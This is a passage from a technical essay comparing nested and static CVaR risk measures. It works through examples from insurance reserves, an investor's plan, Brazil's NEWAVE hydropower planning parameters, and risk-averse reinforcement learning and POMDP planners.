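| CVaR after a bad first year | 20 | 20 |
| Nested CVaR today | 4 | 4 |
| Static CVaR today | 4 | 0.2 |

After a bad first year, an insurer with position X has certainly lost 20. With position Y it must set aside 20 but has a 99 per cent chance of getting all of it back. Nested CVaR treats the two situations as equally bad. Roorda and Schumacher doubt that a small chance of having to reserve an amount is as serious as an equally small chance of losing it.

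They see no problem with the recursion when the insurer could actually exchange the position at a price equal to the risk value. Such an exchange is plausible if ε is close to 1. With ε = 0.9, two stages multiply a probability by at most 1.23. With ε = 0.05, the risk value is a reserve that the insurer will most likely never use, and two stages can multiply a probability by 400.

One can test the objection by counting the cost of the reserve as a loss. Suppose raising 20 after a bad first year costs the insurer c. Adding this cost to the losses from position Y gives a static CVaR of 0.2 + 0.2c. If capital costs 6 per cent, c is 1.2 and the static CVaR is 0.44. It would reach the nested value of 4 only if c were 19, almost as much as losing the 20 itself.

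That could be true of an insurer whose lenders would abandon it after a bad year. But a nested reserve of 4 would not save this insurer either, because it would still be 16 short. Holding the nested value as a reserve makes a shortfall unlikely but not small. In this example, the reserve of 0.2 has the same 1 per cent chance of being too small, so the extra 3.8 does not make a shortfall less likely.

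An insurer could instead use a larger ε at each stage. Using the Tth root of the original ε for T stages brings the combined limit on the adversary back to 1/ε. For two years, this gives √0.05, or about 0.22. The nested value of Y falls to 0.2 as intended, but the value of X also falls, from 4 to 0.89, although its risk arises entirely in one year. Roorda objects that such a rule fixes in advance how bad luck is spread over time, whatever the position.

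### Sequential tail value-at-risk

Roorda and Schumacher propose giving up some consistency instead. They distinguish three requirements. Dynamic consistency is the strong condition that leads to nesting, while sequential consistency only keeps today's risk value within the range of tomorrow's possible values. Conditional consistency, which is weaker still, requires that a position that pays or loses only if a certain event occurs is acceptable today if and only if it would be acceptable once the event has occurred. Static CVaR, recalculated over the remaining period, can fail all three.

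Their own measure, sequential tail value-at-risk, satisfies sequential consistency. In terms of the adversary's factors, its limit is that, along every path,

ξₜ × ξₜ₊₁ × … × ξ_T ≤ 1/ε for every starting stage t.

Static CVaR imposes this limit only for t = 1.

An example from Roorda, with the figures restated as losses, shows the difference on a small tree. A price moves twice, each time rising with probability 3/4 or falling with probability 1/4, and ε is 1/2. An investor who has bet on the price ending where it began loses nothing if it moves once in each direction, 1 if it rises twice, and 2 if it falls twice. After a first rise, the worst half of outcomes consists entirely of losses of 1. After a first fall, it is split equally between losses of 2 and 0. The risk value tomorrow is therefore 1 in both states, but static CVaR today is 1.125, so the risk value is certain to fall, as it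 was with the spread plan.

If two falls cost 4 instead of 2, the measures give three different values.

| | Two falls cost 2 | Two falls cost 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk value after a first rise | 1 | 1 |
| Risk value after a first fall | 1 | 2 |
| Static CVaR today | 1.125 | 1.375 |
| Sequential tail value-at-risk today | 1 | 1.25 |
| Nested CVaR today | 1 | 1.5 |

In the second column, the static adversary doubles the chance of two falls from 1/16 to 1/8 and puts all the remaining weight on two rises. The average loss is 4/8 + 7/8 = 1.375. Under these weights, a second fall is certain after a first, although its probability in the model is 1/4. An investor who reassessed the position after the first fall with ε = 1/2 would allow this probability to rise only to 1/2.

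The sequential measure rules this out. It limits the probability of a second fall after a first to 1/2, so the adversary can give two falls a probability of 1/8 only by giving a first fall a probability of 1/4. Half of that 1/4 goes to a path with no loss, and the average is 4/8 + 3/4 = 1.25. The nested adversary can double the chance of a fall at both stages, which raises the probability of two falls to 1/4 and the average to 1.5.

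According to Roorda, this measure is the most cautious one that satisfies sequential consistency and never exceeds static CVaR. It gives 4 for position X and 0.2 for position Y, so it doesn't count a temporary reserve as a loss. Roorda and Schumacher compute it by linear programming.

The sequential measure can still reverse its ranking of two positions, as it did with the two coins. Suppose position Y loses 110 instead of 100. After a bad first year, its risk value is 22, compared with 20 for X, and after a good first year both are zero. Y is therefore at least as risky as X whatever happens in the first year, yet today the sequential measure gives 0.22 for Y and 4 for X. Like the fixed agent that the outsider exploited, an insurer that chose positions by this measure would pay to exchange X for Y today and, after a bad first year, pay to change back.

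The sequential measure also doesn't solve the problem that Boyle and colleagues found with static reserves. It prevents a reserve requirement that is certain to rise, but still allows one that is likely to rise. Suppose that position Y still loses 100 after two bad years, but the first year is bad with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.05. At ε = 0.05, the sequential reserve is 10, and the insurer has a 10 per cent chance of needing 100 a year later. Nested CVaR would require 100 from the start. The sequential measure therefore suits a company that can raise money when it needs to, while nesting gives more protection to one that can't. Katsuki and Matsumoto (2014), in *Tail VaR Measures in a Multi-period Setting*, also consider the strong condition too severe in practice and propose other measures based on a weaker one.

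### An investor who abandons her plan

Inconsistency harms an investor in a different way, because her plan for later stages affects what she buys now. *On the economic interpretation of time consistent risk averse dynamic stochastic programming* (Rudloff, Street and Valladão, 2011) shows this with an investor who has a wealth of 1 and two periods in which to invest. A safe asset keeps its value. In each period, a risky asset either doubles in value or loses half of it, with equal probability. The investor prefers plans with a higher score, which gives equal weight to her mean final wealth and her average final wealth in the worst 5 per cent of cases. There are four equally likely outcomes, so the worst 5 per cent is the worst outcome.

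If she applies this score once, at the start, the best plan begins with half her wealth in the risky asset. After a loss she has 0.75 and moves it all to the safe asset, while after a gain she has 1.5 and puts it all in the risky one. Seen from the start, this second gamble raises the mean without making the worst outcome worse, because if it fails she still ends with 0.75, the same amount as after an initial loss.

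After a gain, however, each unit in the risky asset now gains 0.25 on average but loses 0.5 in the worst case, so its effect on the investor's score is (0.25 − 0.5)/2 = −0.125. She therefore abandons the plan and moves everything to the safe asset. Under the nested version of the score, the same calculation applies in both periods, so she never buys the risky asset.

Rudloff and colleagues report the two policies. Working out the final wealth under each shows what the change of plan costs.

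| Policy | Final wealth in the four outcomes | Mean | Worst | Score from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static plan, carried out | 3, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 1.313 | 0.75 | 1.031 |
| Static plan, abandoned after a gain | 1.5, 1.5, 0.75, 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.75 | 0.938 |
| Nested plan | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The investor who abandons her plan does worse, by her original score, than if she had never invested. She took the first period's risk partly because she planned to take a second gamble, which she then declined. If she had foreseen this, she would have bought no risky assets, so the nested plan is also the best static plan for someone who knows she will change her mind.

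Rudloff and colleagues treat this as an argument for nesting, but the static plan has the highest score if the investor is bound to follow it, as with the committed agent. They also criticize the plan for ignoring risk after a gain, when she stakes her entire wealth on one coin toss. That is true of the toss viewed alone, but her final wealth under the plan never falls below 0.75.

### Reading the nested value as a sure amount

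Rudloff and colleagues believed that planners avoided nested objectives mainly because these objectives lacked a suitable economic interpretation. They proposed reading the nested value as a certainty equivalent, the sure amount an investor considers just as good as her uncertain wealth. They proved that this reading is correct for any chain of one-period scores with three properties: more wealth never lowers the score, adding a sure amount raises the score by that amount, and zero wealth scores zero.

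After a gain, for example, the static plan offers an even chance of 3 or 0.75. The mean is 1.875 and the worst outcome is 0.75, so the investor would exchange this gamble for a sure 1.3125. After a loss, she has a sure 0.75. At the start, she therefore faces an even chance of 1.3125 or 0.75. Under the same score, this is worth about 0.89, the plan's nested value. Since she can keep her wealth of 1 instead, she rejects the plan.

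A client can check each of these steps. An adviser might ask her whether she would accept 1.3125 in place of an even chance of 3 or 0.75, and choose another ε or weighting if she says no. This is better than describing the value as an average of tail averages.

The investor will find the result harder to check over many periods. If she keeps everything in the risky asset, each period multiplies the nested value by 0.875, so after ten periods it is 0.26. Her mean final wealth would be 9.3, with a 38 per cent chance of losing money. Applying the same score once to her final wealth would give about 4.7. Even if she agrees with every one-period exchange, she may refuse to give up the whole investment for a guaranteed 0.26. She can use the certainty equivalent to see what her answers imply, but not to decide whether to revise them if she dislikes the implication.

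Static CVaR, like nested CVaR, is a sure amount with the same risk value as the uncertain loss. Nesting also replaces every later position with its certainty equivalent. Roorda and Schumacher question this step when the nested value is used as a reserve at a low ε, since nobody would give up 20 to be rid of position Y after a bad first year, when its expected loss is 1.

A certainty equivalent is even less useful to a regulator, who wants to know how often insurers will run out of money, whatever their preferences. She cannot work out that probability from the certainty equivalent. For the simplified policy, the final payment has a 2.1 per cent chance of exceeding the static reserve of 36.5 and about a one in 22 billion chance of exceeding the nested reserve of 95.

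The nested reserve does limit one tail probability, the chance that it will be too small at the next stage, to at most ε. A regulator could test this limit by counting how often insurers have to add to their reserves, which would take far less time than waiting for ten-year guarantees to fall due. But the limit does not restrict how much they would have to add, and in the simplified policy the actual chance of an increase is 2 per cent, below the limit of 5 per cent. She would need to know the chance of an increase and the chance of a final shortfall, as well as the reserve, to judge whether 95 is worth holding.

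## Planning Brazil's hydropower

Brazil's electricity operator stores water to prepare for droughts. Each month it decides how much water to release through turbines and how much fuel to burn instead. Stored water costs nothing to use, but if the water runs out during a drought, the country runs short of power. Brazil had to ration electricity between 2000 and 2001.

The operator plans with NEWAVE, a program that models the next five years in monthly stages. Since 2013 the program has minimised a mixture of the mean and CVaR, nested month by month. Its results are also used in setting the wholesale price of electricity, so the caution in the nested CVaR affects what people pay.

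### Water now or water later

Suppose that releasing one more unit of water would save 110 in fuel this month. Keeping it would prevent a shortage costing 1,000 next month if that month is dry, which has a probability of 0.1. The stored unit is worth 100 on average, so an operator who minimises the mean cost releases it. If the operator treats the probability of a dry month as 0.125, the stored unit is worth 125, so it is better to keep the water and burn fuel.

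This worth is called the water value, and NEWAVE calculates it by stochastic dual dynamic programming (SDDP). The program simulates river inflows to find likely storage levels, then works backward, using linear pieces to approximate the future cost at those levels from below. The slopes of the pieces are the water values.

Before 2013, Brazil added caution in other ways. NEWAVE penalised storage below a minimum curve, and from 2007 a government committee could order plants to burn fuel even when the program's solution did not include it. CPAMP's *Desenvolvimento, implementação e testes de validação das metodologias para internalização de mecanismos* (2013), a report by the official commission that reviews the sector's models, explains that the cost of such orders did not enter the wholesale price, while the water they saved artificially lowered later prices. The commission therefore wanted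 caution built into the program itself, so that prices would reflect it.

### A mean with some CVaR added

The measure it chose is

ρ[Z] = (1 − λ) × E[Z] + λ × CVaR[Z],

where λ is the weight on the tail. Rudloff and colleagues gave their investor the same mixture with λ = 0.5. Brazilian documents write α for the tail share ε and state the pair in per cent, so (50,25) means ε = 0.5 and λ = 0.25.

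CT PMO/PLD's *Avaliação do nível de aversão ao risco nos modelos computacionais do setor* (2026), by a technical committee of the grid operator and the electricity trading chamber, writes this formula with the total operating cost as Z. That looks like a static measure applied once to the whole period. But as CPAMP describes the program, it applies the mixture at every stage. For each storage level it solves the next month under a number of possible inflows, picks out the costliest share ε and gives those cases extra weight. The cost of each case already includes the risk value of all later months, so the recursion is

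Vₜ = min over releases of { fuel and shortage cost in month t + (1 − λ) × E[Vₜ₊₁] + λ × CVaR[Vₜ₊₁] }.

In the worst-case form, the adversary can multiply an outcome's probability by at least 1 − λ and at most 1 − λ + λ/ε. For (50,25), these limits are 0.75 and 1.25. Because the lower limit keeps some weight on every branch, the planner also avoids waste outside the tail, which pure nested CVaR can overlook.

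A monthly factor of 1.25 can compound to 1.25⁶⁰, or about 650,000, over sixty months. If the operator applied the mixture once to the five-year total, the factor could not exceed 1.25.

The larger number is less alarming than it sounds, because it applies only if every one of the sixty months falls in its own worse half. The probability of that is about 10⁻¹⁸ and remains negligible after the adversary raises it. The adversary raises the probability of the worse half from 50 to 62.5 per cent in any one month, and the probability of twelve worse-half months in a row from 1 in 4,096 to about 1 in 280.

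A simple model gives a better idea of the overall caution. Suppose the five-year cost is the sum of sixty independent, normally distributed monthly costs with equal variance. CVaR at ε = 0.5 adds 0.80 standard deviations to a normal cost, so the mixture adds a quarter of that, or 0.20, each month. Over sixty months this comes to 0.20 × √60, or about 1.55 standard deviations of the total. Static CVaR adds the same amount at a tail share of about 15 per cent. Real costs are neither normal nor independent, since a dry month leaves less water for the next, but the calculation shows that the largest factor can be huge even when the overall caution is moderate.

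CPAMP warned in 2013 that ε loses its usual meaning over many stages. For pure CVaR, it gave the level of protection over T stages as εᵀ, but its two examples don't fit this formula. In the first, it put the level for ε = 25 per cent over four stages at about 1.6 per cent, which is the result for three stages. The result for four is 0.4 per cent. In the second, it said that protection against the worst 5 per cent over sixty stages would need an ε of 97.5 per cent at each stage. The formula gives about 95.1 per cent for sixty stages and 97.5 per cent for 120. CPAMP may have used 120 stages because NEWAVE adds five years after the five of interest to stop the plan from emptying the reservoirs at the end.

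### Five pairs since 2013

The first pair was (50,25). CPAMP's minutes record that the members agreed on it, and a timeline by CT PMO/PLD (2026) dates its use from September 2013 and lists four later pairs. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for sixty normal monthly costs.

| In use from | ε and λ (per cent) | Largest factor in one month | Largest factor over sixty months | Equivalent tail share in the simple model |
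|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 50, 25 | 1.25 | 650,000 | 15% |
| May 2017 | 50, 40 | 1.40 | 590 million | 1.7% |
| January 2020 | 50, 35 | 1.35 | 66 million | 3.9% |
| January 2023 | 25, 35 | 2.05 | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.08% |
| January 2025 | 15, 40 | 3.27 | 7 × 10³⁰ | 0.0002% |

The timeline lists dates and other model changes but no reasons. The May 2017 change came two months after the model's shortage cost was simplified to a single level. In January 2020, λ fell from 40 to 35 per cent at the same time as minimum storage levels and a new sampling method were added to the program. CPAMP's *Consolidação das propostas e parametrização do CVaR* (2019) had reviewed the pair together with these improvements. The minimum storage levels may have provided some of the protection that had come from λ, which would explain the lower weight. The 2023 pair was introduced with a new model of river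 inflows.

The reason for the latest change is clearer. In 2025 the operator adopted a hybrid version of NEWAVE, whereas the older version combines the reservoirs of each region into one. According to Miguel (2025), CPAMP had found that (25,35) gave the hybrid version too little risk aversion compared with the older one. In its notice *CMSE define os parâmetros do nível de aversão ao risco dos modelos* (2026), the energy ministry (MME) describes (15,40) in the new version as equivalent to (25,35) in the old one. Yet in the simple model the equivalent tail shares of these two pairs differ by a factor of almost 400. One therefore can't compare two pairs without knowing which program each belongs to.

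In 2026, Brazil uses (15,40) for operation and prices, but still uses the older version, with (25,35), to decide what power plants it will need. On 10 June 2026 the CMSE, the committee that monitors the electricity supply, kept both pairs for 2027.

### What the caution costs

*Risk neutral and risk averse Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming method* (Shapiro, Tekaya and colleagues, 2013) compares plans that minimize average cost with risk-averse plans in computational studies of the Brazilian system, using SDDP for both. In tests of this kind, risk-averse plans lower the highest monthly costs but raise the average cost, with practically no extra computing. The worst five-year totals may not fall as much as the highest monthly costs.

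CPAMP's own tests show roughly how large the effect is. One used the official ten-year expansion plan to 2021 to compare a program without risk aversion with several cautious ones. The figures below are for the Southeast, and the marginal cost is the cost in reais of supplying one more megawatt-hour.

| | No risk aversion | (50,25) | (20,20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly risk of shortage, 2012–2021 | 2.3% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
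| Marginal cost in 2011 | 83 | 178 | 219 |
| Marginal cost in 2015 | 106 | 103 | 103 |
| Marginal cost in 2021 | 99 | 102 | 99 |

With the pair (50,25), the risk of shortage fell by more than half. The marginal cost more than doubled in the first year but was close to the original level by the fifth. The program saves water by burning fuel early, then operates with fuller reservoirs. The pair (20,20) made the first year even more expensive and hardly reduced the risk of shortage any further.

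In a separate test starting from the conditions of October 2012, (50,25) raised average thermal generation by about 500 to more than 3,000 megawatts, depending on the month. Storage across the country was up to about 10 per cent higher. The fuller reservoirs also spilled a little more water, a loss that fuel costs don't include.

### Choosing the pair by simulation

Because ε had no clear meaning over sixty stages, CPAMP chose the pair based on its simulated effects. About sixty specialists compared CVaR with a rival method that penalised storage below a safe surface, looking at fuel costs, shortages, storage levels, marginal costs and spilled water. For each option, they calculated an index relating the extra fuel cost to the reduction in shortage costs. On this index, (50,25) did best in the tests for operation and in the ten-year plans, while the rival method did best in a test based on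 an energy auction. CPAMP judged that (50,25) offered the best compromise between security and cost.

The current method, which the CMSE approved in December 2025, uses a more explicit standard. The operator publishes three reference curves that show, for each month, how much stored energy the country should have at a given level of thermal generation. The committee then tests each pair in a few scenarios:

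1. It simulates a year of operation, month by month.
2. It reads from the curves how much thermal generation each month's storage level requires, up to what the plants can deliver.
3. It divides the thermal generation that the program chose over the year by the total that the curves required.
4. It averages this ratio over the scenarios.

For the 2026 study, CT PMO/PLD fixed ε at 15 per cent and varied λ from 30 to 50 per cent in steps of 5. It used four scenarios, combining inflows at 60 or 80 per cent of the long-term average with reservoirs starting at their low level of January 2021 or their higher level of January 2025. The least cautious tested pair to reach the target of 100 per cent was (15,35).

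The CMSE nevertheless kept (15,40), because it had asked for the existing level of risk aversion to be maintained and this pair came closest to the case in force. This was to be expected, since the case in force already used (15,40) and the new run differed mainly in its slightly updated storage minimums and fixed number of iterations. The comparison could confirm that these updates had changed little, but it couldn't show that the existing level of caution was right. A year earlier, according to the CMSE's minutes, (15,40) had the lowest fuel cost of the pairs that were about as cautious as the model in force or more so, so that comparison also took the existing level as given.

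The ministry argues better from experience, reporting that the charges consumers pay for plants run outside the program's cost order have fallen sharply in recent years and that the committee has had less need to intervene. CVaR was put into the program for this purpose. Even so, most respondents to the consultation wanted less caution. CT PMO/PLD counted 45 valid responses, of which 29 favoured (15,30), 11 (15,40), four (15,35) and one (15,25). Opponents of the existing pair argued that it kept energy costs artificially high without an equivalent benefit. Its supporters pointed to recent dry years and the value of stable rules.

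The averaged ratio is also an imperfect measure of safety. When storage stays above all three curves, the required generation equals the thermal generation the program schedules, up to a ceiling. The ratio is then 100 per cent, or higher if generation exceeds the ceiling. Unneeded generation in one scenario can therefore offset a shortfall in another when the ratios are averaged.

The effect became visible when the committee repeated the study with power plants that had won contracts in auctions in March 2026. For the case in force, the ratio fell by 21.5 percentage points in one scenario, 17.9 in another and 1.4 in a third, and did not change in the fourth, for an average fall of 10.2 points. But in the scenario with the 17.9-point fall, storage never dropped below the curves, and the ratio fell only because less surplus fuel was burned. Nearly half of the average fall therefore came from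 saving fuel, not from a loss of safety.

According to Canal Solar (2026), Comerc, an energy trading company that favoured (15,30), also argued that NEWAVE does not converge adequately, that the extreme scenarios do little to distinguish the pairs, and that the process lacks objective quantitative criteria. Comerc has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its point about the scenarios is fair, since every pair scored exactly 100 per cent in one of the four.

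Simulation partly answers the complaint that nested CVaR has no plain meaning. A minister can understand a 0.9 per cent risk of shortage and compare it with the price of fuel without knowing what ε = 0.15 means at each stage. But the simulation results describe the policy, and the nested value itself remains just as hard to interpret. The results also stop applying when the program changes, as it did in 2025, and the pair of parameters then has to be chosen again.

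The safety standard behind the current method also depends on a choice of tail share. The operator orders 2,000 simulated scenarios by the inflow to the Paraná basin between May and November, then uses CVaR at 1 per cent to select the drought that the reference curves assume. This CVaR is static and is applied to a quantity that is easy to picture, the water that arrives in a dry season. The planners therefore use a static tail average to set how much safety they want, and a nested one to produce a policy that provides it.

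### Estimating the nested value

Comerc's complaint about convergence relates to a general difficulty with nested measures. When a planner minimises the mean, the linear pieces in SDDP give her a lower bound on the best attainable cost, and the average over simulated runs estimates her policy's cost. If the two are close, the policy is nearly optimal. With a nested measure she still gets the lower bound, but she can no longer estimate her policy's value by averaging the total costs of simulated runs.

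To follow the definition directly, she would sample a number of possible inflows for the next month, sample again from each of those, and so on to the last month, then work backward. With 20 inflows a month, there are 3.2 million paths after five months and about 10⁷⁸ after sixty.

She could instead simulate ordinary runs and multiply each total cost by the adversary's factors along the path, but a few runs with very large weights would dominate the average. With (50,25), each month has a factor of 1.25 or 0.75 with equal probability, so the mean squared factor is 1.0625 a month and about 38 over sixty months. 2,000 weighted runs are then about as informative as 53 ordinary ones (2,000/38). With (15,40), the mean squared factor is 1.91 a month and about 2,300 after one year, so 2,000 weighted runs are less informative than one ordinary run.

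Kozmík and Morton addressed this problem in 2015 with importance sampling. The planner draws bad outcomes more often than they occur and adjusts the weights to compensate, so that no run counts for too much. With (15,40), she would draw almost half of her months from the worst 15 per cent. She identifies the worst outcomes from the program's approximate future costs. If these rank the outcomes wrongly, her estimate is too low on average, because the true nested value is the highest that any permitted reweighting can give. Newer methods avoid sampling by solving a dual problem, which gives a guaranteed upper bound.

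Liu and Shapiro (2019), in *Risk Neutral Reformulation Approach to Risk Averse Stochastic Programming*, show that some risk-averse problems are equivalent to minimising the mean in a model where bad scenarios are made more probable before planning begins. This makes the usual lower and upper bounds available again. They test the approach on the Brazilian system. The equivalence is exact if the same outcomes are the worst whatever the planner does. That is roughly true of a single reservoir, where less rain is nearly always worse. With several river basins, the worst outcome can depend on which reservoirs the planner has already drawn down.

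This method also makes the planner's caution easier to discuss, because she can show an engineer the altered inflows and ask whether such a climate is worth preparing for. That question is easier to answer than whether λ should be 35 or 40 per cent.

### Taking the tail average only once

The difficulty disappears if the tail average is not applied to earlier tail averages. Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli (2015), in *Risk aversion in multistage stochastic programming*, study a family of measures that they call expected conditional risk measures. With CVaR, and with Zₜ as the cost in month t, the value is

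Z₁ + CVaR[Z₂] + E[CVaR[Z₃ | what is known in month 2]] + … + E[CVaR[Zₙ | what is known in month n − 1]].

CVaR is applied to each month's cost as seen from the month before, and the results are averaged using the true probabilities. The adversary can therefore multiply the probability of any one cost by 1/ε only once. For machine B, which fails after three faults in a row, this gives the same low value as static CVaR.

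Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli use a small inventory problem to show why the conditioning is essential. A trader buys goods at 2 each and can sell them at 3 in the second period or at 10 in the third. Demand in the second period is 5 or 10. If it is 5, demand in the third period is 3 or 7, and if it is 10, demand in the third period is 1 or 12. If she takes the worst case of each period separately from the start, she prepares for demand of 5 and then 1, which can't happen. She buys 6 units and plans to sell 5 early and 1 late. But when demand turns out to be 5, she abandons this plan, because selling 3 early and keeping 3 guarantees her revenue of 39 instead of 25.

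With the conditional version, at least one plan that is optimal at the start remains optimal when the planner reconsiders it later. She can also treat the reserve in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for each month's CVaR as a decision made one month earlier. The problem then becomes an ordinary one of minimising a mean, so she can easily estimate a policy's value by averaging over simulated runs. Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli solve a pension fund problem this way with standard software.

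The drawback of this simplicity is that the measure depends on when a cost is paid. In the earlier example, the insurer loses 20 if the first year is bad, which has a probability of 0.01, and ε = 0.05. If the insurer pays at the end of the first year, the value is 4. If it pays the same amount a year later, the loss is already certain by the time CVaR is applied, so the value is only the mean, 0.2. Someone could therefore remove almost all of a risk from the calculation by delaying payment.

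Droughts are similar, because the reservoirs have usually been falling for months by the time a shortage occurs. The measure gives extra weight to a bad final month but counts the long decline before it at its true probability. It therefore protects well against sudden events but less well against a slow run of dry months, which Brazil's planners fear most. They could compensate with a smaller ε or with separate minimum storage levels, which they already keep. Either way, they would again have to simulate the policy to find out how much protection it gives.

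## Learning and planning programs in simulation

Brazil's planners used simulation to choose ε and λ because the nested value meant little to them. Researchers who build learning programs can go further by training several programs on the same task, running each one thousands of times and measuring any benefit from the extra caution. Such tests could settle much of the argument about nesting, but apart from those on small problems such as the lava gridworld, few compare nested and static CVaR under the same conditions.

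Rigter illustrates the difference between nested and static CVaR, which he calls dynamic and static risk, with a chain of two random steps that works like the two coins. At ε = 0.5, the chain's static CVaR is 3 and its nested CVaR is 4.

### Equal and matched tail shares

Giving both programs the same ε therefore does not make them equally cautious. Suppose a robot can take a detour with a sure loss of 20 or a short route on which it loses 100 if it slips twice. Each slip has a probability of 0.1. At ε = 0.1, the short route has a static CVaR of 10 and a nested CVaR of 100, so the static program takes the short route and the nested program takes the detour. Which program did better depends on the criterion used to compare them.

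| Judged by | Nested program (detour) | Static program (short route) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 20 | 1 |
| Static CVaR, ε = 0.1 | 20 | 10 |
| Nested CVaR, ε = 0.1 | 20 | 100 |

Each program does better on the measure it was designed to optimize, so these results don't show which program is better. If the nested ε is raised to √0.1, or about 0.32, the nested CVaR of the short route is also 10 and the two programs behave alike.

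But this match holds only for a danger that requires two slips. As with the insurer's position X, nested CVaR at the larger ε gives less weight than static CVaR to a danger that requires only one slip, so the nested program is now less cautious about it. No single pair of tail shares makes the comparison fair for every danger. A better test would run both programs over a range of tail shares, measure the mean and static CVaR of each resulting policy, and compare the two methods' tail losses at the same mean.

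### Learning from a fixed set of data

In some fields, trial and error would be dangerous, so a program has to learn from records of past decisions. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning. The program builds a model of its environment from the records and looks for a good policy in that model. The model is unreliable where there are few records, and a program that maximises the reward the model predicts tends to exploit the model's mistakes.

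Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, use nested risk to address this problem. Their program, 1R2R, trains several neural networks on the same data. The networks' predictions differ more where data are scarce. To simulate a step, the program draws several possible next states from the networks, ranks them by estimated value and, in the CVaR version, continues from one of the worst. It therefore learns from simulations in which bad outcomes are common, and states the networks disagree about look as dangerous as states where chance plays a large part.

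Rigter and colleagues derive the size of this penalty for normally distributed predictions. If chance contributes a standard deviation of σ₁ to the next state's value and disagreement between the networks contributes σ₂, CVaR at ε = 0.1 lowers the value by 1.75 × √(σ₁² + σ₂²). With σ₁ = 3 and σ₂ = 4, the penalty is about 8.8. In a one-step example, the action with the highest predicted mean lay outside the data. CVaR at 0.1 ruled out that action, and also ruled out the best action within the data in favour of one with less variable results.

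1R2R draws from the networks anew at every step, as if their errors were independent, although the true model stays the same throughout. Rigter and colleagues argue that caution at each step is appropriate here because it discourages the program from leaving the data at any point. This is plausible, since one step outside the data may make later predictions worthless, and nesting adds little caution beyond static CVaR when a single mistake is enough to cause harm.

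They tested the program on two tasks in which chance plays a large part. In Currency Exchange, it must convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuates. In HIV Treatment, it sets the doses of two drugs whose efficacy varies. The table gives the average reward in the worst 10 per cent of runs and in all runs, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100.

| Program | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, all runs | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, all runs |
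|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single network | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| ORAAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

The first two rows give the most direct comparison between nested CVaR and the plain average, since the programs differ only in the reweighting. In Currency Exchange, nested CVaR doubled the result in the worst runs and lowered the average by a fifth. The single-network version, which can be cautious only about chance, did almost as well, so most of the benefit came from caution about the exchange rate.

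In HIV Treatment, caution also raised the average, although the scores without it varied widely between training runs. Here the gain seems to come mainly from avoiding poorly known states. RAMBO, an earlier program by the same researchers, did about as well as 1R2R by maximising the mean under a pessimistic model, without accounting for chance. The robot benchmarks without randomness also support this explanation, since training on several of them diverged when Rigter and colleagues removed the risk aversion.

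Among 1R2R's competitors, CODAC and ORAAC are the closest to static methods. Both learn the distribution of total rewards, and Rigter and colleagues set both to CVaR at 0.1. CODAC did slightly better than 1R2R in the worst currency runs but clearly worse in HIV Treatment. But Lim and Malik warn that common methods of this kind may optimise neither static nor nested CVaR, and this could apply to CODAC and ORAAC too. Their poor scores may also reflect the difficulty of learning a whole distribution from noisy data, as Rigter and colleagues suggest for the HIV results.

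Rigter and colleagues scored all the programs in the table by static CVaR at 0.1, because they considered it unclear how to evaluate performance by dynamic risk. The programs trained with different tail shares. CODAC and ORAAC had to use 0.1, whereas Rigter and colleagues tuned 1R2R's risk parameter by running trained policies in the true environment and keeping the setting with the best static score. The experiment therefore shows that a well-chosen nested objective can produce good static results. It doesn't show how to choose ε without trial runs, which learning from fixed data is meant to avoid.

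In a third set of tasks, Rigter and colleagues added random pushes to two simulated robots that hop or walk and can fall over, and made 12 datasets of varying quality. On the eight datasets that came from mediocre policies, the CVaR version of 1R2R averages 37 in the worst tenth of runs, compared with 33 for CODAC and 34 for CQL, a program that maximises the average. On the four that also include runs by an expert, 1R2R averages 37 in the worst tenth and CQL 59. They note that programs that learn a model tend to do less well on such mixed data. On these tasks, how a program learned affected its worst runs more than whether it aimed to avoid them.

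### Planning when the state is hidden

A robot with noisy sensors doesn't know exactly where it is. It keeps a belief, a list of possible states with their probabilities, and revises it after every observation. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) adapts POMCPOW and PFT-DPW, two standard planners for such problems, to nested CVaR. Both planners simulate possible futures from the current belief, arrange them in a tree and choose the action with the lowest estimated cost. The cautious versions take the CVaR, instead of the mean, over the beliefs that may follow each action.

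The experiments used two tasks. In LaserTag, a robot pursues a target on a grid with a noisy range sensor. In LightDark, the robot must find its way using position readings that are accurate only in some places. The planners planned ten steps ahead, with ε = 0.1 and four seconds of computing per decision, and each ran for 200 episodes. The scores are nested CVaRs of cost, so lower is better.

| Planner | LaserTag | LightDark |
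|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW, average cost | 15.06 | 25.73 |
| POMCPOW, nested CVaR | 12.47 | 16.72 |
| PFT-DPW, average cost | 26.04 | 37.68 |
| PFT-DPW, nested CVaR | 16.33 | 18.52 |

The cautious planners reduce the nested value by between 17 and 51 per cent, which shows that they work as intended within a realistic time limit. But Pariente and Indelman judged all four planners by nested CVaR, which only two of them were minimising, so the comparison favoured those two. They report neither the average cost nor the static CVaR, so their results don't show how much the caution raised the average cost or whether it improved the worst episodes.

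The score is also less cautious than its stated level of 0.1 implies. Pariente and Indelman estimated it with a tree of three steps and five branches at each step. With five samples, the estimate of CVaR at 0.1 is the largest of the five. For a normally distributed cost, this is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which matches the true CVaR at about 0.3. The true CVaR at 0.1 is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. A disaster with a 1 per cent chance of following an action would also be missing from the five samples 95 per cent of the time.

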